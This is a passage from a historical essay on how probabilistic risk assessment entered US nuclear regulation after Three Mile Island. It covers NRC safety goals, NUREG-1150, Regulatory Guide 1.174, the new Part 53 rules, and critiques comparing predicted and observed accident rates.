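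The percentages amount to very small annual probabilities. If about five Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first goal allows a risk of five in 10 million. If about two in 1,000 die of cancer, the second allows two in a million. Nobody could check numbers this small by counting deaths near reactors, so regulators could judge compliance only by calculation. NRC staff mostly worked with a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that would average one damaged core per century.

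The goals were policy and had no legal force over individual plants. They mattered most when the NRC considered backfits, which are changes it requires at licensed plants. If a backfit went beyond what adequate protection of the public required, the staff had to show that it would increase safety substantially and that the benefit justified the cost. Suppose a modification costs $2 million and lowers core damage frequency by one in 100,000 per year at a plant with 25 years left to run. It would prevent 0.00025 accidents on average. Ignoring discounting, it is worth buying only if an accident would do more than $8 billion of harm. Utilities could use the same sort of calculation as the staff to defeat a proposed requirement.

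### Every plant examines itself

In November 1988 the NRC asked every licensee to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and it later extended the request to fires, earthquakes and other external events. These Individual Plant Examinations probably did more than any other step to spread the method, because they left almost every plant with its own risk model and some employees who understood it. The examinations varied in quality, and *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True, 2008), a paper for the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, acknowledges that some were fairly simple analyses that could give only general insights.

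While the utilities examined their plants, the NRC was finishing its own successor to the Reactor Safety Study. Within a year of Three Mile Island, several people had noticed that the accident released far less radioactive material than the Reactor Safety Study would have predicted. The NRC therefore reassessed how much material a damaged reactor releases, a quantity called the source term, and published the result in July 1986. It then recalculated the whole risk for a varied group of plants. The final version, *Severe Accident Risks*, appeared in December 1990 and is usually known by its number, NUREG-1150.

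NUREG-1150 covered five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom, which Rasmussen's team had studied, and Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. For each, the analysts estimated how often accidents would damage the core, how the containment building would respond, how much radioactive material would escape and what harm it would do. They used a formal procedure to collect expert judgments and carried the uncertainties through the calculation, so the results were probability distributions rather than single numbers.

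The NRC also handled peer review differently this time. Three formal reviews of the first draft, published in February 1987, found defects in the methods. The NRC then had much of the analysis redone and issued a second draft in 1989. Two more groups, the Kouts committee and a panel of the American Nuclear Society, reviewed that draft, and both advised the NRC to publish it promptly. Before publication, Zion's owner committed to changes that would make certain accident sequences less frequent, and the staff had to revise the Zion results to account for them.

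Bartel describes the results of NUREG-1150 as similar to those of 1975 but somewhat more favorable to the plants. The NRC intended to use the report to guide the plant examinations, prepare operators for severe accidents, rank unresolved safety issues and direct inspections. These uses are much closer to those the Lewis Committee recommended in 1978 than to the AEC's original plan to reassure the public.

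The Kouts committee also noted that the analysts had considered only reactors at normal power, although accidents can begin during startup or shutdown, and had covered external events at only two of the five plants. The analysts had also left out errors of commission, in which an operator does something harmful rather than failing to do something necessary. PRAs commonly omitted such errors because they were hard to model. Operators made an error of this kind at Three Mile Island when they turned off the pumps, which did much to damage the core. Eleven years later, the NRC's most advanced risk study still had no way of representing such errors.

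### From scattered uses to general policy

PRA was common at the NRC by the early 1990s, but the staff used it inconsistently, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained in July 1991. An NRC working group investigated and published *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* in March 1994. The staff were using PRA to review new reactor designs, judge how serious events at plants had been, weigh the benefits of backfits and assign inspectors. The group asked for better guidance, more training and common methods. It also asked for more employees who knew statistics or the reliability of complex systems, specialists General Electric had also lacked in 1953.

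In 1991 the NRC also adopted the maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996. It required utilities to set performance goals for important equipment and monitor whether the equipment met them. Utilities used their PRAs to identify which equipment mattered most to risk, and a later amendment also required them to assess and manage the risk of taking that equipment out of service. The rule extended the use of PRA from licensing to daily work planning. A planner might have to consider, for example, that removing a pump for repairs was riskier when a diesel generator was already out of service.

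The industry had opposed the rule as an intrusion on management. Gaertner and colleagues, writing for the industry in 2008, call it an "enabler" of risk-informed regulation. They credit it with making equipment more reliable and allowing more maintenance while the reactor was running, which made outages shorter and simpler.

The Commission made these practices general policy in August 1995. Its policy statement called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data would support it. PRA was to complement the deterministic approach and support defense in depth, so the design basis accidents remained. This approach is called risk-informed regulation. In risk-based regulation, regulators would decide by the calculated risk alone.

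The NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Until then it had graded utilities largely by judgment, and by the mid-1990s utilities were complaining that inspectors' insistence on prescriptive standards distracted them from significant safety problems. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), members of Congress took up these complaints and demanded more objective criteria and more latitude for utilities. Under the new process, inspectors rate many of the problems they find by how much each one raised the core damage frequency. An increase below one in a million per year is rated green, the lowest category, and an increase above one in 10,000 is rated red. By this stage the pressure for PRA came more from people who thought the NRC was regulating too much than from people who feared another accident.

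### What the utilities gained

A nuclear plant costs a great deal to build and relatively little to fuel, so each day of lost operation is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, worth $720,000 at an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour. Utilities therefore wanted to show that they could safely do some work while the reactor was running, postpone it or skip it.

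Many licenses allowed a plant to run for only three days with an emergency diesel generator out of service. Many plants extended this limit to 14 days by using PRA to show that the added risk was very small and by agreeing to precautions such as checking the weather and limiting other maintenance. They could then overhaul the generators during operation and finish their refueling outages several days sooner. The NRC approved nearly 100 risk-informed changes to individual operating limits in the ten years before 2008.

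The largest single gain in Gaertner and colleagues' account came at the South Texas Project. An emergency generator failed catastrophically, and some replacement parts were obsolete and had to be specially made. The plant used its PRA to win an emergency extension of 99 days. It suspended planned maintenance, brought in temporary generators and kept its average risk for the year below a limit set in advance. At the illustrative price above, 99 days would be worth about $71 million for a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

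Dropping or postponing inspections and tests yielded smaller savings at many more plants. Utilities had traditionally chosen pipe welds for inspection by stress calculations, design features or random selection. With PRA they could choose the pipes whose failure was most likely or would do the most harm. Calvert Cliffs in Maryland dropped 341 inspections per ten-year interval, and the second reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York dropped 97 of 135, which also spared workers radiation exposure. By 2008, 75 plants had postponed a slow test for leaks in the containment building, and most of them had cut about three days from an outage. At Three Mile Island, where the undamaged reactor was still running in 2006, the owner discovered that workers had missed a required valve test. A risk assessment allowed the owner to postpone the test until the next planned outage and avoid a three-day shutdown.

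These figures come from the industry's own research institute, which set out to show benefits, and they exclude the cost of building and maintaining the models. But utilities' choices also suggest that they were motivated by savings. According to an undated EPRI report, only two plants had obtained NRC approval for risk-informed testing of pumps and valves, because most were still concentrating on avoiding forced shutdowns and shortening refueling outages. If safety had been the main attraction, utilities would have had less reason to put off risk-informed testing.

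Safety may have improved too. Gaertner and colleagues report that the average calculated core damage frequency fell by nearly a factor of five between 1992 and 2005, to two in 100,000 per year. Significant safety events also became less common. When they put recent operating data into an older NRC risk model and changed nothing else, the calculated frequency fell by about three quarters, so better equipment performance explains much of the improvement. PRA may have helped by directing maintenance to the right equipment, but decades of operating experience also helped, and the calculation cannot separate the two effects.

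### One decision under Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998 to explain how a utility can use PRA to support a change to its license. EPRI (2026) summarizes the guide's five principles. The change must meet current regulations, unless the utility has asked for an exemption. It must preserve defense in depth and sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the utility must monitor the results.

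The guide defines "small" numerically. The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year as very small. It will generally consider such a change without a detailed calculation of the plant's total frequency, unless there are signs that the total is well above one in 10,000. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the utility must show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC will not normally consider a larger increase. Similar limits, ten times lower, apply to accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could leave.

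Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year, and its owner proposes to keep a generator out of service for longer. If the change adds 4 in 10 million, or about 1.3 percent, the increase counts as very small because it is below one in a million. If the change adds 3 in a million, or 10 percent, the increase falls in the middle band. The change can still qualify because the new total, 3.3 in 100,000, is well under one in 10,000, but the owner has to demonstrate that total.

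The extra burden can decide the outcome. If the original figure counted only failures inside the plant, and fires and earthquakes added another 8 in 100,000, the true starting point would be 11 in 100,000. The larger change would then fail the test, while the smaller one would probably still pass. For either change, the owner would also have to meet the limits on large early releases and the other four principles. A favorable risk estimate could not make up for the loss of an independent layer of protection.

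The example also shows how much the NRC had changed since its warnings of January 1979. Twenty years later, a calculated increase of a few in a million could help determine how long a generator stayed out of service. People came to dispute whether the estimates were accurate enough for such fine distinctions, especially when utilities used the estimates to relax requirements.

PRA did not displace the older rules. In the early 2000s the industry asked the NRC to relax the requirement to design for the sudden break of the largest coolant pipe, an accident that contributed little to the risk estimated in PRAs. The NRC worked on the change for more than a decade and then abandoned it. According to Bartel, a 2012 proposal for a formal agency-wide risk-management framework also led to no policy action. Utilities had the most success applying PRA to one plant's license at a time.

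### New reactors and the 2025 executive order

The NRC has recently gone further for new kinds of reactors. In 2019 Congress told it to write a licensing framework for advanced designs by the end of 2027. POWER's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024) explains that the framework was to be voluntary and open to any reactor technology, because the existing rules, Parts 50 and 52, had developed around large light-water reactors. Many design basis accidents make little sense for a reactor not cooled by water.

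On March 25, 2026, the NRC affirmed the final Part 53 rule. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA largely complements other analyses under the older rules but is central under Part 53. Applicants are to use it to decide which equipment matters most for safety and to plan for emergencies and security. They propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, and their analysis must cover external hazards, interactions between several reactor modules, and unfamiliar fuels and coolants. This brings back the problem Hanauer raised in the 1960s, because a reactor that has never run has no failure history of its own.

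By then the NRC was also working under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The order called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and faster licensing. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (January 2026) asked whether the NRC's deterministic and probabilistic methods would still apply under the new regime, and what would happen if the agency failed to be "efficient." The final Part 53 rule partly answers the first question by giving PRA a larger role, but it originated in the 2019 law and would probably have existed without the order.

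The NRC issued its main response to the order on July 1, 2026. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency proposed 17 sets of changes in 553 pages, including risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism." He expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

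In October 2026 the NRC completed a narrower rule, which ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes as the first major reactor rule change finalized under the order. Developers can now support a commercial application with data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Such data can show how a design behaves, but a short demonstration provides little evidence about rare accidents. By the reasoning the Planning Research Corporation used in the 1960s, developers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show with 95 percent confidence that its frequency is below one in 10,000 reactor-years. Applicants will still need some form of risk analysis to estimate how often such accidents would occur.

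The NRC also needs people who can check that analysis. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports unusually high attrition at the agency and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced staff. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics opposed the October rule, and some commenters feared that it would weaken independent review. The NRC answered that applicants must still meet every existing requirement. In November it issued guidance for the new pathway, and The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the agency also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

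### How much the accident explains

The accident explains much of what the NRC did in the 1980s. It prompted the action plan, sharpened the agency's concern about Zion and Indian Point, and raised the questions about radioactive releases that led to NUREG-1150. It also made severe accidents a permanent subject of regulation, which is why the NRC asked utilities in 1988 to examine every plant. Without that request, far fewer utilities would have had a risk model when they later looked for ways to shorten outages, so the savings of the 1990s depended partly on work that followed from the accident.

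The accident at Three Mile Island explains much less about what regulators did with the method. The failed scrams at Salem led to one rule, and the finding about station blackouts dated from 1975, before the accident. The Reactor Oversight Process grew out of complaints about excessive regulation. The industry conducted its early studies to prevent new requirements and its later ones to relax existing ones. Memories of the meltdown alone would not have led a utility to calculate whether it could leave a generator out of service for 14 days.

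The Kouts committee wrote that Europeans accepted the Reactor Safety Study's methods much more readily than Americans did, partly because they recognized them as an extension of F. R. Farmer's work in Britain. West Germany carried out a similar study with comparable results, and designers in Germany and Sweden changed their plants in response to risk studies. None of these countries had needed a reactor accident of its own to take the method seriously. But their engineers also knew about Three Mile Island, so the comparison with Europe is rough and cannot establish what would have happened without the accident.

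Without the accident, PRA would most likely still have entered regulation, but more slowly. The NRC already had a policy in favor of PRA, a research office run by people who believed in it, and a list of defects to correct. But it had no reason to hurry, and most utilities had no reason to pay for models of their own plants. The accident gave the NRC a reason to hurry, and the requirements that followed gave utilities much of their reason to pay for the models. Lower operating costs then gave utilities a reason to keep using them long after the accident had stopped driving policy.

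## The case that the method's numbers were trusted too far

Regulatory Guide 1.174 gave weight to calculated changes in risk of a few in a million per year, and critics doubted that anyone could calculate risk that precisely. Stephen Hanauer, who had helped plan the Reactor Safety Study, wrote in May 1975 that "you can make probabilistic numbers prove anything." In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2017) argued that four decades of practice had proved Hanauer right.

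Practitioners usually reply that PRA is for finding and ranking a plant's weaknesses, and that regulation is risk-informed, so no decision rests on the number alone. This reply holds only if the rankings are more reliable than the totals. It also doesn't answer criticism of the totals, which the NRC does use, for example when it checks whether a plant's core damage frequency is below one in 10,000 per year. The obvious way to check a total is to compare it with the record of actual accidents.

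### One accident in 440 reactor-years

The Reactor Safety Study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. In February 1979, a month before Three Mile Island, *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* put the experience of licensed American plants at about 440 reactor-years. If melts occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−440/20,000), or about 2.2 percent. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the chance would be about 20 percent. The accident is therefore evidence for the higher rate, under which it was about nine times as likely.

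How much this should change someone's view depends on what they believed before. Someone who had thought the study's rate nine times as likely to be right as the higher one should afterward consider the two equally likely. The study also gave a range, which the Lewis Committee thought too narrow. At the top of that range, five times the central estimate, the chance of an accident by early 1979 was about 10 percent. An accident that early was unlikely under the study's figures, but it did not refute them.

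Some defenders of the study questioned whether Three Mile Island counted as a core melt, since only part of the core melted and the steel vessel held. Without it, the record is 440 reactor-years without a melt, which favors the lower rate by only about 1.2 to one. The case for counting it is stronger, because Rasmussen's team generally assumed that a core without adequate cooling would melt completely, and so would have classed the failures at Three Mile Island as a core melt. The accident also plainly counts under the later measure, core damage frequency.

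A more serious objection is that the calculation stops at the accident, which makes the rate look as high as possible. American light-water reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, and one accident in about 4,440 reactor-years favors the higher rate by only 1.4 to one. But utilities changed their plants a good deal after 1979, so the later record may show that reactors became safer, not that the original estimate was right.

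### Counting near misses

The Lewis Committee had recommended using the study's methods to analyze near misses, which are much more common than meltdowns. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) traces the NRC's precursor program, which began in the summer of 1979, to that advice. Minarick and Kukielka published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They screened about 19,400 reports of events at American plants from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail, and identified 169 precursors, events that completed part of a path to core damage.

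For each precursor, the analysts asked what else would have had to go wrong. In February 1973, for example, ice jammed the valves supplying two pumps at the Maine Yankee plant. The plant would have needed those pumps in a small loss-of-coolant accident, though nothing was leaking at the time. The analysts put the outage at 360 hours, about 4 percent of a year. If such leaks occurred once in 100 reactor-years, to take a round number, the chance of one during the outage would be about 0.0004. The analysts would then multiply this by the chance that the remaining equipment and the operators also failed. They counted a failure as only a tenth of a failure if operators could easily correct it from the control room.

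To get an overall rate, the analysts added the probabilities for the 52 most serious precursors and divided the sum by 432 reactor-years. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because a core can be severely damaged without melting completely.

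Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the upper figure, since one accident in 432 reactor-years is 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. William Cottrell, whose center at Oak Ridge ran the project, asked in the preface whether conditions in early 1979 made such an accident likely every four years or every 100. He thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to 100 times too high. In February 1983, a staff reviewer objected that treating the accident as a certainty biased the total, according to the NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983). Joseph Minarick conceded that the upper figure might be three times too high.

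The study also gave a low rating to an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that closely resembled Three Mile Island, because the utility's report had left out important details. When the analysts rechecked a tenth of the original reports, they found four precursors they had missed, which suggested that the study had caught about 83 percent of all precursors.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, concluded that the rate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) described how it reached this result. The institute reasonably objected that the event trees were too generic to reflect actual equipment and that the analysts had given operators too little credit for improvising. But it also added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, which automatically lowers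 the rate, and it gave plants credit for improvements made after the accident. Its result may have been a fair forecast for the 1980s, but it could not show how dangerous the plants had been in the 1970s.

Robert Minogue, who directed the NRC's research, made a similar argument. The revised precursor estimate was 1.3 to 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, while published PRAs averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. He considered the two "not inconsistent" if one excluded Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and an incident at Rancho Seco in California, whose causes he assumed utilities had fixed. But these were the three worst events of the decade, and excluding them removes much of the evidence that the PRA figures were too low.

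He was franker about the limits of the numbers, calling the overall core damage frequency the precursor program's least reliable product and the list of important events its most reliable. One key input, the failure rate of backup feedwater systems, came from just eight events. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) agreed that the method was reasonable for ranking but that nobody should treat the frequency as an absolute estimate. They worked for Science Applications, which also employed the study's two authors.

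The precursor data supported part of the Reactor Safety Study. Most of the study's failure rates for individual systems, and its frequencies for upsets such as lost feedwater, agreed with the data within a factor of ten. The totals differed by more, and Minogue thought this was because PRAs could not yet model certain shared causes of failure and subtle interactions between systems. The practitioners' own data were evidence of the weakness that critics had identified in 1975.

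A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, about 2.5 in 10,000. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* also reported a decline, although not all components of it were statistically significant. Minogue warned that the later period had only eight serious precursors, compared with 52 in the earlier one.

The industry and the NRC kept disagreeing about the risk of individual events, though the gap between their estimates narrowed. Lochbaum calculates that the industry's estimates averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten worst precursors of the 1970s and 12.7 percent for ten serious violations since 2000, and he concludes that the gap hardly changed. His first average includes Three Mile Island, which both sides rated as a certainty. Without it, the industry's estimates for the other nine events averaged about 2 percent of the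 NRC's, so the gap shrank from a factor of about fifty to about eight. He also took the later cases from the NRC's two most serious categories, which favors events with high NRC estimates. A factor of eight still matters, because each category covers a tenfold range of risk.

### Twin plants with different risks

*Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputed that PRA could even rank a plant's weaknesses. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were built from the same Westinghouse blueprints. Callaway's risk assessment ranked flooding in one electrical room as the most likely cause of core damage. Wolf Creek has the same room, but its owner calculated a flooding risk there ten times lower. A small loss-of-coolant accident ranked fifth at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek, and the calculated probabilities differed by a factor of twenty.

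The owners had used different methods and assumptions, so the errors in their estimates might not cancel when the estimates were compared. A single analyst could still use a consistent model to compare two pumps at Callaway. But if another team might have ranked the plant's main weaknesses quite differently, a utility cannot be sure that it is fixing the right ones.

Lochbaum's other comparisons are less persuasive. The core damage frequency at Indian Point 3 was 27 percent higher than at its neighbor, Indian Point 2, which is close agreement for estimates this uncertain. The Tennessee Valley Authority originally calculated one core damage accident in 3,030 years for Watts Bar and one in 26,525 years for its sister plant, Sequoyah. That is a ninefold difference, though the report's summary gives it as thirteenfold. The utility later revised the Watts Bar estimate to one in 12,500 years. Lochbaum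 suggests that it adjusted the assumptions until the answer was acceptable, but he does not show what it changed. Correcting mistakes or improving the plant could also have lowered the estimated frequency.

His last case is the backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into a boiling-water reactor if the control rods fail. Pennsylvania Power & Light estimated that this system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. With monthly or quarterly tests at the 35 American boiling-water reactors, that rate would produce one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC records found three reports of failures in less than two years. One came from the utility's own plant, Susquehanna, where both pumps were inoperable. At Big Rock Point in Michigan, the system had been useless for at least 13 years.

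These reports are not a random sample, and equipment that regulators class as inoperable may still work. The case at Big Rock Point is the most revealing because routine testing had evidently missed a severed pipe. A model based on failures during tests would have counted the system as working for all those years.

PRAs also left out design errors, which amounted to assuming that plants had none. Utilities reported 3,540 such errors to the NRC between 1985 and 1994. In January 1999 Ashok Thadani, the NRC's research director, acknowledged the omission and called it a "recognized weakness." He said that a plant either has a design error or does not, so the problem is not one of chance. But analysts could still use how often inspectors find design errors to estimate the chance that a plant has an undiscovered one.

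The report also cites a government laboratory's analysis of 20 events in which human performance accounted for an average of more than 90 percent of the added risk. In PRAs, it accounted for only 5 to 8 percent of total risk. The laboratory had chosen unusually significant events, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Lochbaum wanted the NRC to stop relaxing inspections and tests until it had fixed these problems. He complained partly that the NRC had no minimum standard for PRAs, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 2002. A standard makes studies easier to compare but does not guarantee that their estimates of total risk are right. If a plant's model underestimated risk tenfold throughout, a proposed change calculated to increase risk by 4 in 10 million would really increase it by 4 in a million, too much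 for the NRC's "very small" category. Other safeguards might still justify the change, but the low estimate would make it look easier to approve than it should be.

### Accidents nobody listed

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in systems as complex and fast-moving as reactors, small failures would occasionally combine in ways nobody had foreseen. Safety devices also add new ways for parts to interact. Perrow therefore considered some serious accidents inevitable, however many failures analysts listed.

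An event at Davis-Besse in June 1985 fits this description. It began when a main feedwater pump stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* recounts that operators then faced twelve separate equipment malfunctions in about twenty minutes, several with a shared cause, and made errors of their own. Both the main and backup feedwater systems shut down, and the operators could not restart them from the control room.

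Practitioners answer that they do not need to predict every detail. An event tree has a branch for losing all feedwater, whatever combination of faults causes it. Minogue concluded that analysts could have predicted most precursors at this level of detail, and that the eight most serious from 1980 and 1981 all belonged to known types of accident. He did not expect PRA to identify every way a component might fail.

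The known types of accident did not include every possible one. At Rancho Seco in 1978, a dropped light bulb caused an electrical fault that cut power to many control room instruments, and the reactor then cooled too quickly. Rapid cooling can crack an old, brittle pressure vessel still under high pressure. Minogue acknowledged that this was arguably a new class of accident, and that PRAs modeled the operators' errors at Three Mile Island poorly.

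Omissions like these matter most when the calculated risk is low. Suppose the accidents on an analyst's list add up to one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but the analyst has missed a type of accident that causes one in 5,000. The true total is one in 4,000, and most of the risk comes from the missing type. The rankings of the listed accidents may be sound, but the utility can't use them to reduce its largest risk.

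In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid, which plants of this type add to the cooling water, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at the bottom of the hole only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the coolant. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of December 2001, but they let it run until mid-February, partly on the basis of a risk estimate.

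If the lining had burst, it would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident. PRAs already covered such accidents, but they did not treat acid eating through the lid as a realistic cause. Two years earlier, Lochbaum had criticized PRAs for assuming that pressure vessels never fail and that equipment does not wear out with age. The corrosion supports his criticism, although better inspections would have caught the damage without any change to the models.

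### Fukushima and shared causes

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Emergency generators started as designed, but a tsunami more than twice the height the plant was built to withstand then flooded most of them, along with the panels that distributed their power. Three reactors melted down. Having several generators protected the plant if one failed, but the water reached nearly all of them at once. An air-cooled generator survived and helped save two other reactors.

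Flooding is especially hard to assess because a sea wall may keep a site dry until a slightly higher wave overtops it, and then dozens of components fail together. Engineers need a good estimate of how often the rarest waves occur, but reliable measurements cover only a short period. In 2008 the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a wave could reach more than 15 meters there, but it did not raise the plant's defenses before the 2011 disaster.

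Analysts usually calculated risk for one reactor at a time, but Fukushima Daiichi had six. Suppose each of three reactors has one chance in 10,000 of melting down in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three melt in the same year is one in a trillion. If the only possible cause is a flood that would melt all three, the chance is one in 10,000. The estimate for each reactor is the same in both cases, so a study of one reactor would not reveal the difference.

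An accident at one reactor can also make another harder to save. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer 2013) describes how radioactive fallout from the first explosion hampered work on the neighboring reactors. Operators had to borrow flashlights from nearby homes to read their gauges. Perrow had warned in 2007 that building reactors close together would let trouble spread between them. A PRA that assumed neighboring reactors could provide spare power or staff would have included help that might be unavailable in a major disaster.

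John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that experts "disowned" the failure of their risk assessments after Fukushima. Some said the assessment had not failed because the wave exceeded what the plant was designed for. Others blamed Japanese regulators or an old reactor design, which implied that assessments elsewhere remained sound. Still others said engineers had since fixed the problem. *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), a version of his argument for general readers in The Ecologist, pointed out that weak tsunami defenses were not limited to old reactors.

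His history is not always reliable. For example, he treats the Rasmussen report and WASH-1400 as two studies. But his argument about excuses does not depend on this. If experts can always explain why an accident should not count, no accident can show that their estimates were wrong. Minogue's decision to set aside the three worst events of the 1970s fits this pattern well.

*A Personal Commentary on* (2022), a blog post replying to Downer, accepts that Fukushima exposed devastating oversights. But it argues that every engineering failure is a failure of the design basis, so tracing Fukushima to a poorly chosen wave height is ordinary diagnosis, not an excuse. Practitioners can add that the wave height came from the older, deterministic approach, and that a PRA covering tsunamis might have exposed the danger. Fukushima is therefore strong evidence against trusting a PRA that leaves out floods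 or treats each reactor separately, but weak evidence against a thorough one. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021) examines how Japan interpreted, used and abandoned PRA before and after the accident.

Such explanations are legitimate if they lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Minogue assumed that utilities had fixed the causes of three accidents, which implied that similar events would become rarer, and the American record since then is consistent with that. Saying that Japan was different predicts very little unless the speaker also says what would count as a failure elsewhere.

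### Observed and predicted frequencies

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The simplest estimate of the accident rate divides the number of accidents by that total. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima as three accidents gives a rate of one per 4,800 reactor-years or so. Counting each melted core separately gives five melts, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. Leaving out Three Mile Island because it released little radiation gives four, or one per 3,600 or so. Adding smaller melts, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, would raise the rate.

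Counting Fukushima as three accidents instead of one also makes the evidence against the Reactor Safety Study look stronger. At the study's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more independent accidents in 14,500 reactor-years is about 4 percent, and the chance of five or more is about one in 1,000. But the three melts at Fukushima had the same cause, so treating them as independent greatly exaggerates the evidence. The record still makes the study's estimate look too low as a worldwide average, though Rasmussen's team never meant it to cover a Soviet reactor like the one at Chernobyl.

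The blog post and the other counts all put the observed rate above one in 10,000. But a true rate of one in 10,000 would still produce three or more accidents about 18 percent of the time. The Ecologist is right that accidents have been more frequent than official estimates implied, but the evidence is much weaker against some estimates than others. Developers of new reactors have claimed core damage frequencies of around one in a million or lower. Past accidents easily rule out such a rate for the old fleet, but nobody claimed it for those reactors.

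It will take a long time to determine the current accident rate from operating experience. Suppose one side believes the rate is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years and the other believes it is one per 3,000. A world fleet of 400 reactors accumulates 4,000 reactor-years in a decade. The chance of a decade without an accident is 67 percent at the lower rate and 26 percent at the higher, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. After 25 years without an accident, the evidence would favor the lower rate by about ten to one.

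Minogue wrote in 1983 that most published PRA predictions were already obsolete, partly because owners had fixed the weaknesses the studies found. Such fixes are a good reason to carry out a PRA, but they also mean that a plant rarely stays the same for long enough to test the original estimate. Downer (2016) contrasts reactors with aircraft, whose reliability estimates can be accurate. Airliners of similar design make millions of flights, so manufacturers learn fairly quickly when an estimate is wrong.

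Regulators could test parts of a PRA sooner. Utilities could publish their expected rates of diesel failures, lost feedwater and power cuts, then compare them with the next few years of operation. Separate teams could analyze the same plant without seeing each other's results, to show how much the rankings depend on the analysts. The two sides could also agree in advance on whether a partial melt counts, and whether three reactors destroyed by one flood count as one accident or three. These tests would improve the failure-rate estimates and reveal disagreements between analysts, but they could not measure the risk from causes that every team overlooked.

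## What allowed an accident to revive the method

Surprisingly, a meltdown helped a method that had put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 reactor-years. In the NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock writes that Three Mile Island "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report." The Commission's own documents from January 1979 show that he overstates the case when he calls PRA dead for the two months before the accident. Still, Tom Murley, who later directed reactor regulation at the NRC, recalled that the Commission's decision "had a chilling effect on the staff." That effect did not last, and six features of the case might explain why.

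### Six conditions at Three Mile Island

Most safety work had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study had also warned about small loss-of-coolant accidents and human error, and the accident involved both. But Bartel notes that the team had studied a Westinghouse reactor, while Babcock & Wilcox had built the one at Three Mile Island. The team also had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed.

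The method survived the NRC's rejection because the Commission disowned the study's summary and total risk estimate but supported wider use of PRA. The NRC also still had trained staff. According to Wellock, Levine had built a group around veterans of the study to look for regulatory uses. After the accident, inquiries with the authority to influence the NRC reviewed the record and recommended more risk assessment.

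The accident also exposed the public to little radiation, and the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. Investigators could reconstruct the failures and the operators' decisions almost minute by minute. Utilities later saved money with PRA, which helps explain why the method lasted.

Three Mile Island met all six conditions, so that case alone cannot show which of them mattered. An earlier accident at another American plant met several of them and had a different result.

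### Why the Browns Ferry fire led to rules instead

In March 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry held a candle near a newly sealed cable opening to check for air leaks, and the flame set fire to the foam seal. Woods, Salley and Nowlen report in *A Short History of Fire Safety Research* that candles had started several fires this way before, and that workers had beaten them out with a flashlight. This one burned for almost eight hours, largely because the operators feared that water would short out safety equipment. It damaged more than 1,600 cables.

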